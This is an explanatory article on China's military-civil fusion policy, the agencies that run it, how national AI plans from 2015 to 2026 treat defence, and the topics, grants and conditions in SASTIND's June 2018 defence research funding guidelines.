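# Military-civil fusion in China's AI strategy and the defence-industry guidelines on cutting-edge technology

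## What military-civil fusion is and which bodies run it

Military-civil fusion (军民融合, *junmin ronghe*) is the Chinese policy of combining civilian and military resources so that each side strengthens the other. These resources are mainly technology, but also include factories, money, logistics and trained people. The military beneficiary is the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party. Lafferty's *Civil-Military Integration and PLA Reforms*, a chapter in a US National Defense University study, describes the ideal as a system in which one investment yields several kinds of benefit. For example, a civilian and a military institute would not each receive a grant for the same research, and the PLA would buy ordinary goods from civilian suppliers.

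Cost is a large part of the motive for military-civil fusion. According to Lafferty, Chinese leaders concluded that the defence budget alone could not pay for the modern military they wanted. They were reluctant to raise it steeply because they thought this would slow the economy and partly blamed the fall of the Soviet Union on its attempt to match American military spending.

Under the policy, civilian technology can enter the military (民参军) and military technology can enter civilian products (军转民). Tang calls these "spin-on" and "spin-off" in a 2026 analysis, *New Five-Year Plan Could Boost PLA Combat Power*. AI transfers are mostly spin-on because private companies lead the field.

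Civil-military integration (军民结合, *junmin jiehe*) is an older and narrower policy with a confusingly similar name. *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (Bitzinger, Evron and Yang, 2021) gives the classic definition, in which defence and civilian producers share technologies, processes, staff and plant. They may do this inside one factory, inside one company with separate production lines, or across a whole sector that draws on a common pool of research. Fusion covers all of this and extends beyond industry to logistics, personnel and mobilization for war (The Strategy Bridge, *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States*).

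English texts do not always distinguish fusion from the older, narrower policy. In March 2015 China Daily (2015) taught Chinese learners of English to translate 军民融合 as "civil-military integration", and Lafferty uses that phrase throughout for what is plainly fusion. The Strategy Bridge prefers the literal "fusion" because it conveys how much wider the newer policy is. It is worth checking which Chinese term "civil-military integration" translates in any English text from the past two decades.

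### From arms factories to a national strategy

The policy began in the early 1980s under Deng Xiaoping, when arms makers with spare capacity turned to consumer goods. In a sixteen-character slogan, Deng told them to combine the military with the civil and peace with war, to put military products first, and to make the civil support the military. Ordnance plants assembled motorcycles and missile plants made refrigerators. Bitzinger and colleagues report that by the mid-1990s former weapons factories produced about 70% of China's taxis and 65% of its motorcycles. Many of the factories lost money, and the PLA benefited little. End-use restrictions kept the aircraft industry's imported machine tools out of military production, and the technology that was transferred went mostly from military to civilian use.

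In the mid-1990s, under Party leader Jiang Zemin, the government turned from converting factories to building up dual-use industry, which serves both civilian and military needs. Spin-on, the military use of civilian technology, became an explicit aim in the defence industry's plan for 2001 to 2005, and in 2002 a Party Congress took up the principle of locating military potential in civilian capabilities. Much of the later policy was therefore in place before it was called military-civil fusion. *China's National Defense in 2004* (2004), a government white paper carried by China Daily, sets out a commitment to "two-way transfer" of high technology and to dual-purpose industries as the main body of the defence sector.

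*China's Military-Civil Fusion (MCF) Strategy* (Chu, 2022), a thesis from the US Naval Postgraduate School, attributes the changes in emphasis to security threats. It argues that Jiang, and later Xi Jinping, looked to private high-tech firms for military technology because they faced several security pressures at once, while Deng and Jiang's successor, Hu Jintao, saw the world as less threatening. Shipbuilding gained most in these years. Yards that had learnt modular construction on commercial orders, often with Japanese, South Korean or German partners, later built better warships at the same sites.

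Hu introduced the word "fusion" into the Party's official language at its 2007 congress. Results remained limited outside a few sectors. Bitzinger and colleagues cite the scholar Tai Ming Cheung's estimate that fewer than 1% of China's commercial high-tech firms had ever done defence work.

Xi then made fusion a national strategy, but sources date this step anywhere from 2013 to 2017 because they count different events. The best-founded date is 2015. On 12 March 2015, Xi urged the PLA's delegates to the national legislature to carry out the strategy, as Beijing Review (2015) reported the next day. Lafferty writes that Xi raised fusion to a national strategy at the same meeting. The Politburo, the Party's leadership body, ratified the decision a year later. The 2017 date could refer to either the founding of a Party commission for fusion that January or the Party Congress that October, when,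 according to Bitzinger and colleagues, Xi's vision took full form.

The two remaining dates are weaker. Jamestown Foundation's *Civil-Military Fusion and the PLA's Pursuit of Dominance in Emerging Technologies* mentions 2014 in passing and does not link it to any event. 王's *中國軍工產業之發展*, a Taiwanese study of China's arms industry, dates Xi's rule and the defence reforms that came with it, including fusion, from 2013, so that year marks a change of leader rather than a decision about fusion.

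Singer (2021), in *China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy*, observed that the term "military-civil fusion" (军民融合) had since all but disappeared from official documents, even as the government strengthened and extended the policy. Searching Chinese documents for that term alone will therefore miss part of the policy. Xi had meanwhile begun using another phrase, "integrated national strategic system", in August 2016, and he added "and capabilities" in March 2023, according to *China Pursues 'National Strategic Integration' for its Centenary Goals*, from the Indian defence institute MP-IDSA. In 2018 he told military delegates that fusion was a prerequisite for building the integrated system, and the Jamestown Foundation's *Xi Seeks to Reinvigorate Military-Civilian Integration* concludes that the system is the goal and fusion is the means.

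The policy remains in effect. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) records that the Party's Central Committee sought to spur fusion in July 2024 by reforming the defence industry. The five-year plan of March 2026 contains a new provision for better "green channels", which are fast routes for cutting-edge civilian technology to reach the military. Tang takes the repetition of the same goals in successive plans as a sign that earlier reforms fell short. That is plausible, because special fast routes would hardly be needed if the ordinary ones worked well, but a government may also repeat a goal because it still holds it.

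### Who does what

Before 2017 no single body was in charge of military-civil fusion. A 2010 directive on weapons research and production spread responsibility among at least twenty institutions, Lafferty reports. The highest government office working only on fusion was a department inside the industry ministry. It still had the older term *junmin jiehe* in its name, and it could not give orders to higher-ranking agencies. In 2012 the government added a coordinating group of officials from 23 military and civilian departments, but they all held the same rank, so none of them could settle a dispute.

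The remedy was the Central Commission for Integrated Military and Civilian Development, which the Party announced on 22 January 2017 and Xi chairs. Its original members included three others from the Politburo's Standing Committee, the small group at the top of the Party, and two vice-chairmen of the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi commands the PLA. The commission decides policy and coordinates, while other bodies run laboratories and buy weapons. Those bodies sit on two separate chains of command, a military one and a civilian one that runs through the State Council, China's cabinet.

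| Body | Answers to | Role in fusion |
|---|---|---|
| Party commission for integrated development | Politburo and its Standing Committee | Decides policy and coordinates the other bodies |
| Central Military Commission | Party leadership; Xi is chairman | Commands the PLA; its Equipment Development Department runs the PLA's website for procurement notices |
| Science and Technology Commission | Central Military Commission | Directs defence science strategy and military work on frontier technology |
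| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | State Council | Sets industrial plans and standards; oversees SASTIND |
| SASTIND | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Regulates the defence industry and funds research for it |
| Ministry of Science and Technology | State Council | Steers civilian science and shares in managing institutions that do both civil and military research |
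| Defence conglomerates | The state, as owner | Develop and build weapons |

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defence (SASTIND) is a civilian agency outside the PLA, but its history makes it easy to mistake for a military body. In 1982 the leadership merged several offices into a defence science and industry commission under the joint control of the Central Military Commission and the State Council. The PLA took over that commission's committee of scientific advisers in 1998 and replaced it with today's Science and Technology Commission in 2016. The civilian remainder lasted until March 2008, when a restructuring plan dissolved it, moved its functions, except those for nuclear power, into the new industry ministry, and created SASTIND under that ministry, as Xinhua's *Highlights of institutional restructuring plan* (2008) reported. SASTIND and the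 Science and Technology Commission both now fund or direct advanced research for defence.

China's Ministry of National Defense's *Defense Technology* (2009) described the reorganized defence industry as a system with "a small core, extensive cooperation and a large military potential reserve among civilians". The parent ministry's public profile is much more civilian. China's State Council's *Ministry of Industry and Information Technology* (2014) gives a short list of the ministry's duties, from industrial planning to information security, that does not include the defence industry.

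SASTIND drafts policies, laws and regulations for the defence industry and manages exports of the weapons it develops, according to Lübbers's *SASTIND State Administration for Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense*, a profile by a German technology centre. It also pays for research, some of it for civilian purposes. Beijing Institute of Technology's *国防科工局科研项目* (2022), a guide to SASTIND projects at that university, lists programmes for basic defence research, early-stage civil space research, engines and explosives, supporting products for military equipment, technical foundations and the reprocessing of spent nuclear fuel.

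The same guide shows how a project comes about:

- SASTIND asks institutions to suggest topics, organizes an assessment of them, and publishes a guideline, which is in effect a call for proposals.
- Researchers write proposals to fit the guideline. The university checks the budgets and the paperwork and submits the proposals.
- SASTIND has an evaluation agency review them and then decides which projects to approve.
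- The successful teams write a detailed task statement, which SASTIND puts through another review. They report every year and finish with a financial audit and a test against the project's technical targets.

Guidelines such as SASTIND's on cutting-edge technology therefore come near the start of a long process. They are good evidence of what the regulator wanted to fund, with some input from the institutions that hoped to receive the money, but they cannot show whether any PLA unit later got a working product.

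The defence conglomerates are the large state-owned groups that build China's weapons. They work in ordnance, aircraft, ships, space, nuclear technology and military electronics. 王 places them at the core of the defence industry, with the private firms that joined under fusion beside them, and counts seven of the conglomerates among the world's twenty largest arms companies in 2020. The ordnance conglomerate, Norinco Group (中国兵器工业集团), had 223,000 staff and assets of 578 billion yuan at the end of 2024. It says it is the only conglomerate that equips all of the army, navy, air force, rocket force, information support force and armed police.

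Groups of this size appear ambivalent about fusion. They have long sold to civilians, and Lafferty found that defence companies with long experience of the civilian market concentrated on selling to it and made little effort to draw on civilian resources in their own work. For AI, drawing on civilian resources is the half of the policy that matters.

### Why AI suits the policy

Lafferty quotes an article in *Qiushi*, the Party's theory journal, according to which new technology spread mainly from the military to civilians in the twentieth century, whereas disruptive change now usually starts in the civilian sector. AI is the clearest example. Private companies lead the field and have the engineers, data and computing power that an arms maker would otherwise have to build from nothing. The State Council's AI development plan of July 2017 therefore includes fusion as one of its methods.

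AI methods also serve many purposes with little change. A program that finds cracks in photographs of railway track can use the same principle to find vehicles in drone pictures, though it needs new training data. A language model that summarizes business reports can also summarize intelligence reports. By contrast, Bitzinger and colleagues found that China built its civil and military planes in separate plants and enterprises, with little overlap in technology outside helicopters and perhaps transports, so work on airliners offered fighter designers few benefits. Lafferty reports that Chinese analysts often claim that over 80% of the technologies in the equipment of leading militaries are dual-use. That figure is weak evidence because it depends on what one counts as a technology.

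The PLA wants AI for what it calls intelligentization (智能化), which means building AI into weapons, command and operations. In PLA thinking, this follows mechanization and informatization. An informatized force uses sensors, networks and communications to get more out of its existing units. Intelligentization adds machines that interpret sensor data, propose or make decisions, and steer uncrewed vehicles. Bitzinger and colleagues count cloud computing, big-data analytics, quantum computing and autonomous systems among the technologies that make it possible, several of which start as commercial products.

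None of this puts a company's AI model into PLA use. Bitzinger and colleagues describe the obstacles to earlier spin-on: commercial firms guarded their intellectual property, military secrecy made sharing difficult, and the defence market was hard to enter. The main dispute about the policy is how far Xi's version has overcome these obstacles, and that dispute has consequences abroad. *Myths and Realities of China's Military-Civil Fusion Strategy* (2021), from the Washington think tank CNAS, notes that senior officials of the first Trump administration used fusion to justify a broad range of policies.

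The evidence in that dispute consists of policy texts, funding calls, rules, procurement records, the PLA's own writings and individual cases of the military obtaining commercial products. These sources can conflict because they cover different stages: what leaders order, what the PLA buys and what its units can use. A project may pass one stage and fail at the next. The people who write the documents also have different aims, since a ministry advertises its ambitions while an officer who wants reform dwells on what does not work.

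## What the national AI plans say: civil, military and dual-use

From 2015 onwards, Chinese ministries issued a series of plans that mentioned AI, and foreign analysts have tried to sort them into civil, military and dual-use. *Artificial Intelligence, Strategic Stability and Nuclear Risk* (Boulanin, Saalman and colleagues, 2020) includes a timeline that begins with the industrial plan Made in China 2025, from May 2015, and colour-codes each entry as civil, military or both.

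The labels "civil", "military" and "dual-use" come from Boulanin and colleagues, writing for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. They use the same three colour-coded labels for American policy, and their chart includes no rule for choosing between them. The State Council did not divide its July 2017 AI plan into these categories. In DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), by four China specialists, the plan's main line is to integrate AI with "the economy, society and national defense".

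It is hard to argue with a label that has no rule behind it. Three tests make the sorting checkable:

- Issuer: who signed the document? A ministry under the State Council is civilian, and a department of the Central Military Commission is military.
- Purpose: what uses of AI does the document set out?
- Money: who may take the funding? If civilian researchers can draw on a defence programme, or arms makers on a civilian one, the programme is to some degree dual-use whatever its title.

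The table applies them to eight documents. Most of the detail on the 2016 plans and the megaproject comes from *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (Ding, 2018), an Oxford study of Chinese AI policy.

| Document | Issuer | Stated purpose | Who may take the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plan for strategic emerging industries (2016) | State Council | Industrial growth; AI is sixth of 69 tasks | Unclear |
| Robotics plan (April 2016) | Economic planning commission, industry and finance ministries | 100,000 industrial robots a year by 2020 | Unclear |
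| Internet Plus AI plan (May 2016) | Economic planning commission, industry and science ministries, internet regulator | An AI market worth hundreds of billions of yuan | Unclear |
| "AI 2.0" megaproject (February 2017) | Science ministry, on a proposal from the Chinese Academy of Engineering | Research, including swarms and autonomous systems | Research teams, probably through grants |
| 2017 AI plan (July 2017) | State Council | Economy, society and defence | Users of existing state funds and private capital |
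| Science and technology plan for military-civil fusion (August 2017) | Science ministry and the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission | Joint civil and military research | Unclear |
| Industry ministry's action plan (December 2017) | Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | AI products, chips and smart factories | Unclear |
| SASTIND guidelines (June 2018) | SASTIND | Research for the defence industry | Applicants include universities |

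The money test produces the fewest answers because most of these documents set aims and leave funding to separate budgets and competitions. Only the SASTIND guidelines invite applications for funding.

The three plans of 2016 are civil on every test that gives an answer. In the emerging-industries plan, AI ranked behind internet infrastructure, radio and television networks, and big data. The industry ministry's action plan is almost as clearly civil. *Künstliche Intelligenz*, an analysis from ETH Zurich (Fischer 2018), lists connected cars, service robots, face recognition and AI-assisted medical diagnosis among the plan's products. The ministry also oversees SASTIND, so it is arguably not a purely civil issuer, but classifying the plan as military on that basis would make every Chinese plan for cars or televisions a defence plan.

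The megaproject is harder to classify as civil or military because its issuer is civilian but its subjects include swarm intelligence, a dual-use field that studies how many machines or people can coordinate without a single controller. *Battlefield Singularity* (Kania, 2017), a study of how the PLA thinks about AI, suggests that the PLA may use swarms to overwhelm the defences of American aircraft carriers. A warehouse operator could use related methods to coordinate robots. The purpose of the research remains undetermined until someone uses it to build a system.

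The science and technology plan for military-civil fusion is openly dual-use, and it is the only one of the eight plans that a civilian ministry and a military commission issued together.

The SASTIND guidelines are civil by issuer, military by purpose and mixed by funding. SASTIND is a civilian agency, but its *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry at the Grassroots* (2018) seeks research for the defence industry on themes such as autonomous control and brain-machine intelligence. Xi'an Jiaotong University posted the notice on its own website, presumably because it expected some of its researchers to apply. Purpose should count most, since a university engineer who takes this funding is doing defence research.

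Boulanin and colleagues also cite the guidelines as a sign that the state is building AI capacity at the local level, probably because the English title includes the word "grassroots". But the Chinese term, 强基, means strengthening foundations, and the rest of the title concerns basic research and cutting-edge technology, not towns or provinces.

Some local plans are more explicit about the military than the national ones. CSET's *Tianjin Municipal Action Plan for Military-Civil Fusion Special Projects in Intelligent Technology* summarizes one from Tianjin, a port city near Beijing. The city wanted a platform by 2020 that would develop intelligent technology for six defence industries, from nuclear work to military electronics. The plan's main tasks included closer cooperation with the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences on drones and "intelligent operating systems". A civilian body issued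 this plan too, so classifying it by issuer alone would obscure its military purpose.

The purpose test also has a weakness, because it depends on the documents being candid. Boulanin and colleagues find that Chinese AI documents put most weight on the civil sphere. They suggest this is because civilian firms lead the technology, the economic gains are large, and civilian bodies can more easily work with and learn from foreigners. If that last reason mattered much, officials had a motive to keep military aims out of documents that foreigners would read. However, the State Council published a paragraph on fusion in its most prominent AI plan, which is evidence against concealment.

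"Civil" also includes public security. The 2017 AI plan has a section on it that covers video analysis, biometric identification and police products, and describes AI's role in keeping society stable as "irreplaceable". These uses count as civil because the police are not part of the PLA, so a reader who takes "civil" to mean commercial or harmless will misjudge a good part of the plan.

### The 2017 AI plan and its targets

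The State Council completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. Its targets come in three steps, with separate figures for a "core" AI industry and for related industries:

| Year | China's intended position | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with globally advanced levels | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies and applications | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan |
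| 2030 | The world's primary AI innovation centre | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |

Some secondary accounts misstate these targets. Boulanin and colleagues give the 2020 figures as the goal for 2030. Fischer describes the steps as catching up with the United States by 2020, overtaking it by 2025 and leading the world by 2030, but the targets do not mention a rival country.

Ding explains that the figures are for gross output, which adds an industry's sales to other industries to its sales to final users. One market research firm put the AI industry's gross output at about 10 billion yuan in 2016 and expected around 15 billion in 2017. By that estimate, meeting the 2020 target required tenfold growth in three years. Ding cautions that the State Council may have started from a different estimate. The line between core and related industries is also unclear, so whether China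 met a target depends partly on which companies one counts.

All of these numbers are economic. The plan lists defence alongside manufacturing, medicine, cities and agriculture as a field where AI should be in wide use by 2025, and includes it again in the goals for 2030, but gives no figure for it in either place. An official could use the plan to report success or failure on industrial output, but it contains no such measure for the PLA.

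### What the plan orders on fusion

Military-civil fusion is the fourth of the plan's six main tasks. It comes after the research system, the "smart economy" and the "intelligent society", and before infrastructure and major science projects. DigiChina's translation uses the phrase "military-civilian integration" and covers the task in one paragraph of ten sentences.

Much of the paragraph is about bringing AI into the military. It says AI should support command and decision-making, defence equipment and "military deduction", which Kania takes to cover war-gaming, simulation and planning. It also calls for civilian researchers to join major national defence AI projects, and for AI of all kinds to enter defence innovation quickly. One sentence instead calls for guiding defence AI towards civilian uses. The rest covers common technical standards, open access to research platforms, and regular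 communication between research institutes, universities, companies and "military industry units".

It is much less clear who has to do any of this. The paragraph names only those four groups, which are supposed to communicate. It does not name an agency to set up the mechanism, include the PLA as a party to it, or set a deadline. Most of its verbs, such as "promote", "guide" and "encourage", do not require officials to produce anything in particular. Other parts of the plan are far more specific. Four boxes list the basic theories, key technologies, support platforms and infrastructure that the State Council wanted, including items as specific as marine robots and chips modelled on the brain, but none of the boxes is for fusion.

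The plan also sets no budget for military-civil fusion. Its chapter on resources calls for officials to make full use of existing finances and leaves the dominant role in allocating resources to the market, with help from angel investors, venture capital and public-private projects. Kania calls the plan "reportedly a multibillion-dollar initiative", which may well be right about what the state went on to spend.

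The chapter on implementation widens the gap. It puts a Party-state group on science reform in charge of coordination and places an implementation office inside the Ministry of Science and Technology. It does not mention the Central Military Commission or the Party commission for fusion that Xi had set up six months earlier. The omission matters because the ministry is a civilian body and cannot give orders to the PLA. Boulanin and colleagues nonetheless count the fusion commission's office and two departments of the Central Military Commission among the organizations working on AI. The plan left the duties of these bodies to be settled elsewhere.

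The State Council also calls for military and civilian users to share AI research platforms "in accordance with" existing rules on fusion, leaving questions about secrecy and access to those rules. Under the principle of openness, it promotes both open-source sharing and two-way conversion of military and civilian research. The plan has no guidance for cases where the two conflict, as they must whenever a military user wants to keep an improvement secret.

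Boulanin and colleagues conclude, partly from the call for regular communication, that crossover between civilian and military AI is likely to grow. The text supports the claim that the leadership wanted it to grow, but gives little indication of the pace because it does not assign the work to anyone.

### Economic gain or military power

Ding finds that economic benefit was the primary and immediate force driving China's pursuit of AI. He describes a central government that gave direction while ministries, companies, laboratories and local governments each pursued their own interests, rather than a single national project run from the top.

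Ding's best evidence is the friction between ministries. The Internet Plus AI plan of 2016 gave four agencies a mandate to advance the AI industry. A year later the State Council handed the implementation office to one of them, the science ministry, and left the other three out of the plan. Ding cites an analyst at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, who saw this as the science ministry staking a claim. In December 2017 the industry ministry responded with its own action plan. By the time the implementation office formally opened, 15 bodies had a part in it. There had been similar friction over China's long-term science plan of 2006. Some 2,000 officials, researchers and managers helped draft it, and prominent scientists attacked the draft in the journal *Nature*.

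Cities and firms also acted without waiting for Beijing. Tianjin announced a $5 billion fund for the AI industry a month before the national plan. Kania notes that Baidu's chief executive had campaigned since 2015 for a state-backed "China Brain" project, so some of the policy may have begun as corporate lobbying. In October 2017 the e-commerce company Alibaba announced $15 billion for research and development.

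Kania, one of the four translators of the 2017 plan, considers AI a high-level priority within the national agenda for fusion, and thinks fusion could let the PLA take full advantage of private-sector progress. She connects the plan's line about command decision-making with statements by senior officers. One of them, Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, then head of the Central Military Commission's Science and Technology Commission, predicted that AI would bring about a profound military revolution. On this view, the paragraph on fusion is short because the military detail belongs in military documents, and its inclusion in a State Council plan matters more than its length.

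The two accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Ding asks what drove the policy in the near term and Kania asks what it might do for the PLA. Ding agrees that the degree of fusion will be critical in judging whether AI transforms the Chinese military. Kania agrees that the PLA had no formal AI strategy in 2017, and she expects continued obstacles to sharing, acquiring and fielding AI systems. Both also describe the same trigger, the victory of AlphaGo, a program from the British laboratory DeepMind, over the Go champion Lee Sedol in March 2016. Two professors who advised on the 2017 plan called this a "Sputnik moment" for the government, and PLA thinkers held a workshop the next month on what it meant for command.

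The text of the plan alone supports Ding's reading better. Its targets, details and organization are all civilian, and the military reading relies on speeches and articles outside it. Using those sources is fair, though, because leaders can have an aim without budgeting for it. CNAS (2019) later concluded that China's leaders, including Xi, consider being at the forefront of AI critical to both military and economic competition.

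Ding's finding suggests that fusion does not always work smoothly, because a ministry or company that follows its own interests will help the PLA when it expects to benefit. Tianjin, for example, evidently thought that work with a military academy would help its AI industry. But a firm with a large consumer market may see little reason to work with a slow and secretive customer, and nothing in the 2017 plan changes that.

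### From military-civil fusion to "AI Plus"

The State Council's main AI policy since then is the "AI Plus" initiative, set out in an August 2025 document. The emphasis has moved from inventing AI to using it. The targets are for more than 70% of relevant users to have intelligent devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030, with further goals for 2035. The document covers six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public welfare, governance and international cooperation. Defence is not among them, although military-civil fusion was a main task in 2017.

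The new policy gives regions and institutions even more discretion than the old one did. United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent everything* says that the policy does not specify exactly which activities should take place and lets regions and institutions act according to their own conditions. Local officials can therefore include defence work or ignore it. The initiative also has a security purpose that is not obvious from its six headings. An analysis in Jamestown Foundation's *Strategic Snapshot*, written a few months before the August document, finds that the government expects AI Plus to help modernize both the economy and its system for social stability.

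A follow-up document from the industry ministry (MIIT) and other agencies, the *Implementation Opinions on the "AI + Manufacturing" Special Initiative*, has appendices on the use of large AI models in aerospace, semiconductors, new materials and other industries. Some of these industries also arm the PLA. The plan is still civil in issuer and purpose, and an aircraft factory may use better software only for airliners. But if a company makes both civil and military aircraft, the plan could improve its military work without any official ordering it, even though the text does not use the word "military".

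The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 makes the military connection explicit. Its "green channels" for civilian technology come close to the 2017 AI plan's call for AI to enter defence innovation quickly.

The omission of defence from the six areas of AI Plus may be part of a wider shift in official language from "military-civil fusion" to the "integrated national strategic system", which Singer did not interpret as a weakening of the policy. Another possible explanation is that a policy to spread AI through shops, hospitals and offices has little need for a chapter on defence. The green channels are evidence against the claim that the state has given up on moving civilian technology into the PLA. The plans cannot show whether officials avoid the old phrase to escape foreign attention.

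### What a plan is evidence of

The plans show that AI became a higher priority between 2016 and 2017, when it went from one of 69 tasks to the subject of its own State Council plan. Within that plan, military-civil fusion was enough of a priority to get its own task, but not a figure or a budget. Fischer thinks the 2017 plan served mainly to signal that the leadership had made AI a priority, and describes its strategies as vague compared with its ambitions. She also points out that the industry ministry had a detailed action plan ready within half a year, so the signal had an effect, at least on the civilian side.

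Ding records a cynical view that the megaprojects repackage programmes ministries were already running. If that is correct, spending on a megaproject may not be spending on new research. To measure results, Ding scored countries on chips, data, research and commercial activity, giving China 17 and the United States 33. He acknowledges that the measure is rough. All four components also measure civilian strength, so a high score would not show that a country's army had a working system.

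## What the defence-industry guidelines on cutting-edge technology required

In June 2018 SASTIND, the regulator of China's defence industry, issued a funding call titled *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects*. The guidelines list 41 research topics, set the size of the grants and specify who may apply. A funding call is better evidence of an agency's priorities than a plan, because the agency has to decide what it will pay for and on what terms.

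AI is a minor part of the call. Five of the 41 topics are clearly about AI, and another six have the word "intelligent" in their titles. The condition most directly relevant to military-civil fusion is that a civilian or private organization leading a project must bring in a user from the defence industry.

### Which editions are available

The June 2018 edition is public in full, both in Chinese and in an English translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Searches for the Chinese title (基础研究与前沿技术项目指南) have turned up no copy of a 2017 edition. Kania does not list one either in her November 2017 review of funding sources for military AI. She names two other SASTIND documents: a "2025" plan for the defence industry that includes intelligent manufacturing, and an opinion encouraging the use of advanced industrial technology such as intelligent robots.

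The Chinese original contains some signs of earlier rounds. SASTIND refers to "this batch" of guidelines (本批指南), says it has taken account of projects already under way, and refuses further support to university disciplines that already have projects under the 2016–2020 plan. It had evidently funded similar work before, but that does not establish that it issued a call with the same title in 2017. If it did, the topics, grants and rules may have been different, so the 2018 text is only the nearest available substitute.

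SASTIND also expected the programme to continue. It told the departments forwarding applications that the quality of their proposals would be an important basis for the next year's budget. One edition of the guidelines cannot show whether AI's share rose or fell in later years.

At least one military call for proposals from 2017 survives. That spring, the PLA's navy, 海军 (2017), invited proposals for early-stage research on naval equipment, with 31 public items and 38 classified ones. Organizations could read the classified items only at enquiry offices in six cities. The navy excluded any organization that was under foreign control or whose legal representative was not a Chinese citizen. This call came from an armed service, so it doesn't show what SASTIND wanted in 2017. But if SASTIND also withheld some topics in 2018, its 41 public ones are an incomplete list.

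### What kind of document it is

The guidelines belong to the defence basic research plan (国防基础科研计划), one of SASTIND's regular funding programmes. SASTIND attached them to a 6 July 2018 notice encouraging universities and research institutes to apply for grants. They bind only applicants and the departments that forward applications, not the whole defence industry, and they do not set a technical standard for military AI.

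According to NDU Press (2019), China's defence research funding comes mainly from parts of the central budget outside the official defence budget, most notably the part allocated to SASTIND. A researcher who tracks only the official defence budget will therefore miss these grants.

CSET's introduction to the translation describes the topics as areas of interest to the PLA, which is probably right on the whole. SASTIND cites the needs of weapons or military systems to justify three of the five themes that contain topics. But its stated aim is to build up a reserve of technology and improve the defence industry's capacity to innovate. Institutions also help to suggest topics, so some may reflect a laboratory's existing work more than a request from the PLA.

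The topic on recognizing targets is a clearer case of military demand. Kania found that the PLA was already funding automated target recognition based on machine learning in 2017, before SASTIND issued its call.

### Six themes and 41 topics

The call has six themes. The first five contain the 41 topics, which SASTIND divides into 17 Key Tasks and 24 Incubation Areas. A Key Task must yield something that others can use or test, such as a prototype, a software system or a technical standard. An Incubation Area is for earlier-stage research and should yield theories, methods or an understanding of how something works.

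| Theme | Key Tasks | Incubation Areas | Titles with "intelligent" (智能) | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligent detection and autonomous control | 4 | 4 | 4 | Image intensifiers for low light; adaptive flight control for rockets |
| Brain-machine intelligence and biology | 6 | 5 | 2 | Exoskeletons; shock absorption modelled on animals |
| Information security and communications | 2 | 5 | 3 | Flaws in firmware; protection against electromagnetic pulses |
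| Power sources | 4 | 7 | 2 | Wearable power supplies; self-repairing batteries |
| Dynamics of complex systems | 1 | 3 | 0 | Shock loads in joined structures; electromagnetic launch |
| Total | 17 | 24 | 11 | |

The sixth theme has no set topics. It funds basic research at universities in defence-related disciplines that SASTIND has already approved, and the universities choose the projects.

The table shows how broad the call is. Power sources have 11 topics, while intelligent detection and autonomous control, the first theme and the one that sounds most like AI, has eight. Even within that theme, SASTIND wanted better night-vision components and small detectors for terahertz radiation, which lies between microwaves and infrared light. These sensors may supply images to an AI system, but building them is a problem in physics and electronics.

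### How much of it is AI

Eleven of the 41 titles (27%) contain 智能 ("intelligent"). This is a generous measure of how many concern AI, because Chinese engineers apply the word to many kinds of automatic equipment. "Intelligent management" of a power supply could mean a neural network that predicts demand, or a simple controller that switches between batteries.

Five topics, or 12%, are AI on a stricter reading:

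- Target recognition (Incubation Area): methods for recognizing and tracking targets in complex scenes with the help of cloud computing. The Chinese phrase 云端协同 can also mean that a remote data centre and the device in the field share the work.
- Battlefield decisions (Incubation Area): methods for reasoning and decision-making in a virtual battlefield that covers several domains, such as land, sea and air.
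- Human-machine control (Incubation Area): methods for combining human and machine intelligence in the control of a system.
- Firmware flaws (Key Task): software that finds vulnerabilities in firmware, the code built into devices such as radios and routers.
- Secrecy levels (Key Task): software that uses big-data analysis to decide how secret an electronic document should be and when to lift the restriction.

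The English version of the last topic, "intelligent fixed decryption", misleadingly suggests code-breaking. The Chinese term, 定解密, combines the words for setting and lifting a document's secrecy level. An analyst relying on the translation could easily mistake an office tool for a cyber weapon.

A few other topics are borderline. SASTIND asked for exoskeletons that adapt to the wearer and for adaptive flight control in launch vehicles. Both could involve machine learning, but engineers were building adaptive controllers, which adjust their own settings during flight, long before current AI methods existed. The titles alone do not show which approach SASTIND had in mind.

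The three topics closest to combat were target recognition, battlefield decisions and human-machine control. All three were Incubation Areas, and SASTIND asked for theory and methods. The two AI topics that had to produce working software or a prototype were about information security.

The virtual battlefield topic also concerns simulation, which is quite different from command in a real war. Kania reports that an AI system called CASIA-Prophet had already beaten human teams 7 to 1 in September 2017, at a national war-gaming contest at the PLA's National Defense University. SASTIND was still asking for basic methods nine months later, possibly because winning a war game with fixed rules is much easier than handling a simulation of joint operations across several domains.

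The firmware research could serve defence or attack. SASTIND lists the topic under a theme about making China's own weapons and military information systems more secure, and a manufacturer would want to find flaws in its products before an enemy did. The same program could also search a foreign router for flaws to exploit. In the guidelines, SASTIND neither asks for attack tools nor indicates that the research is limited to defence.

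### Grants and conditions

SASTIND offers three types of project, with different grants and expected results:

| Type of project | State grant (yuan) | Expected results | Most organizations per project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key breakthrough (for a Key Task) | 3–5 million | Prototypes, software, standards | 3 |
| Incubation and development (for an Incubation Area) | 1–3 million | Theories, methods, mechanisms | 2 |
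| Discipline support (for universities) | 0.5–1 million | Stronger disciplines, trained researchers | 2 |

Projects run for two to three years. A university may propose at most two discipline-support projects. Teams that won a national defence innovation award in 2017 can receive up to 2 million yuan for one project of their choice.

An organization cannot take part in two competing bids for the same topic. The project leader must be a permanent employee of the lead organization with at least a deputy senior rank, such as associate professor or senior engineer, and must not be running another defence basic research project in 2019. These conditions suit universities and state institutes, where staff normally hold formal ranks, but may exclude excellent young engineers at start-ups.

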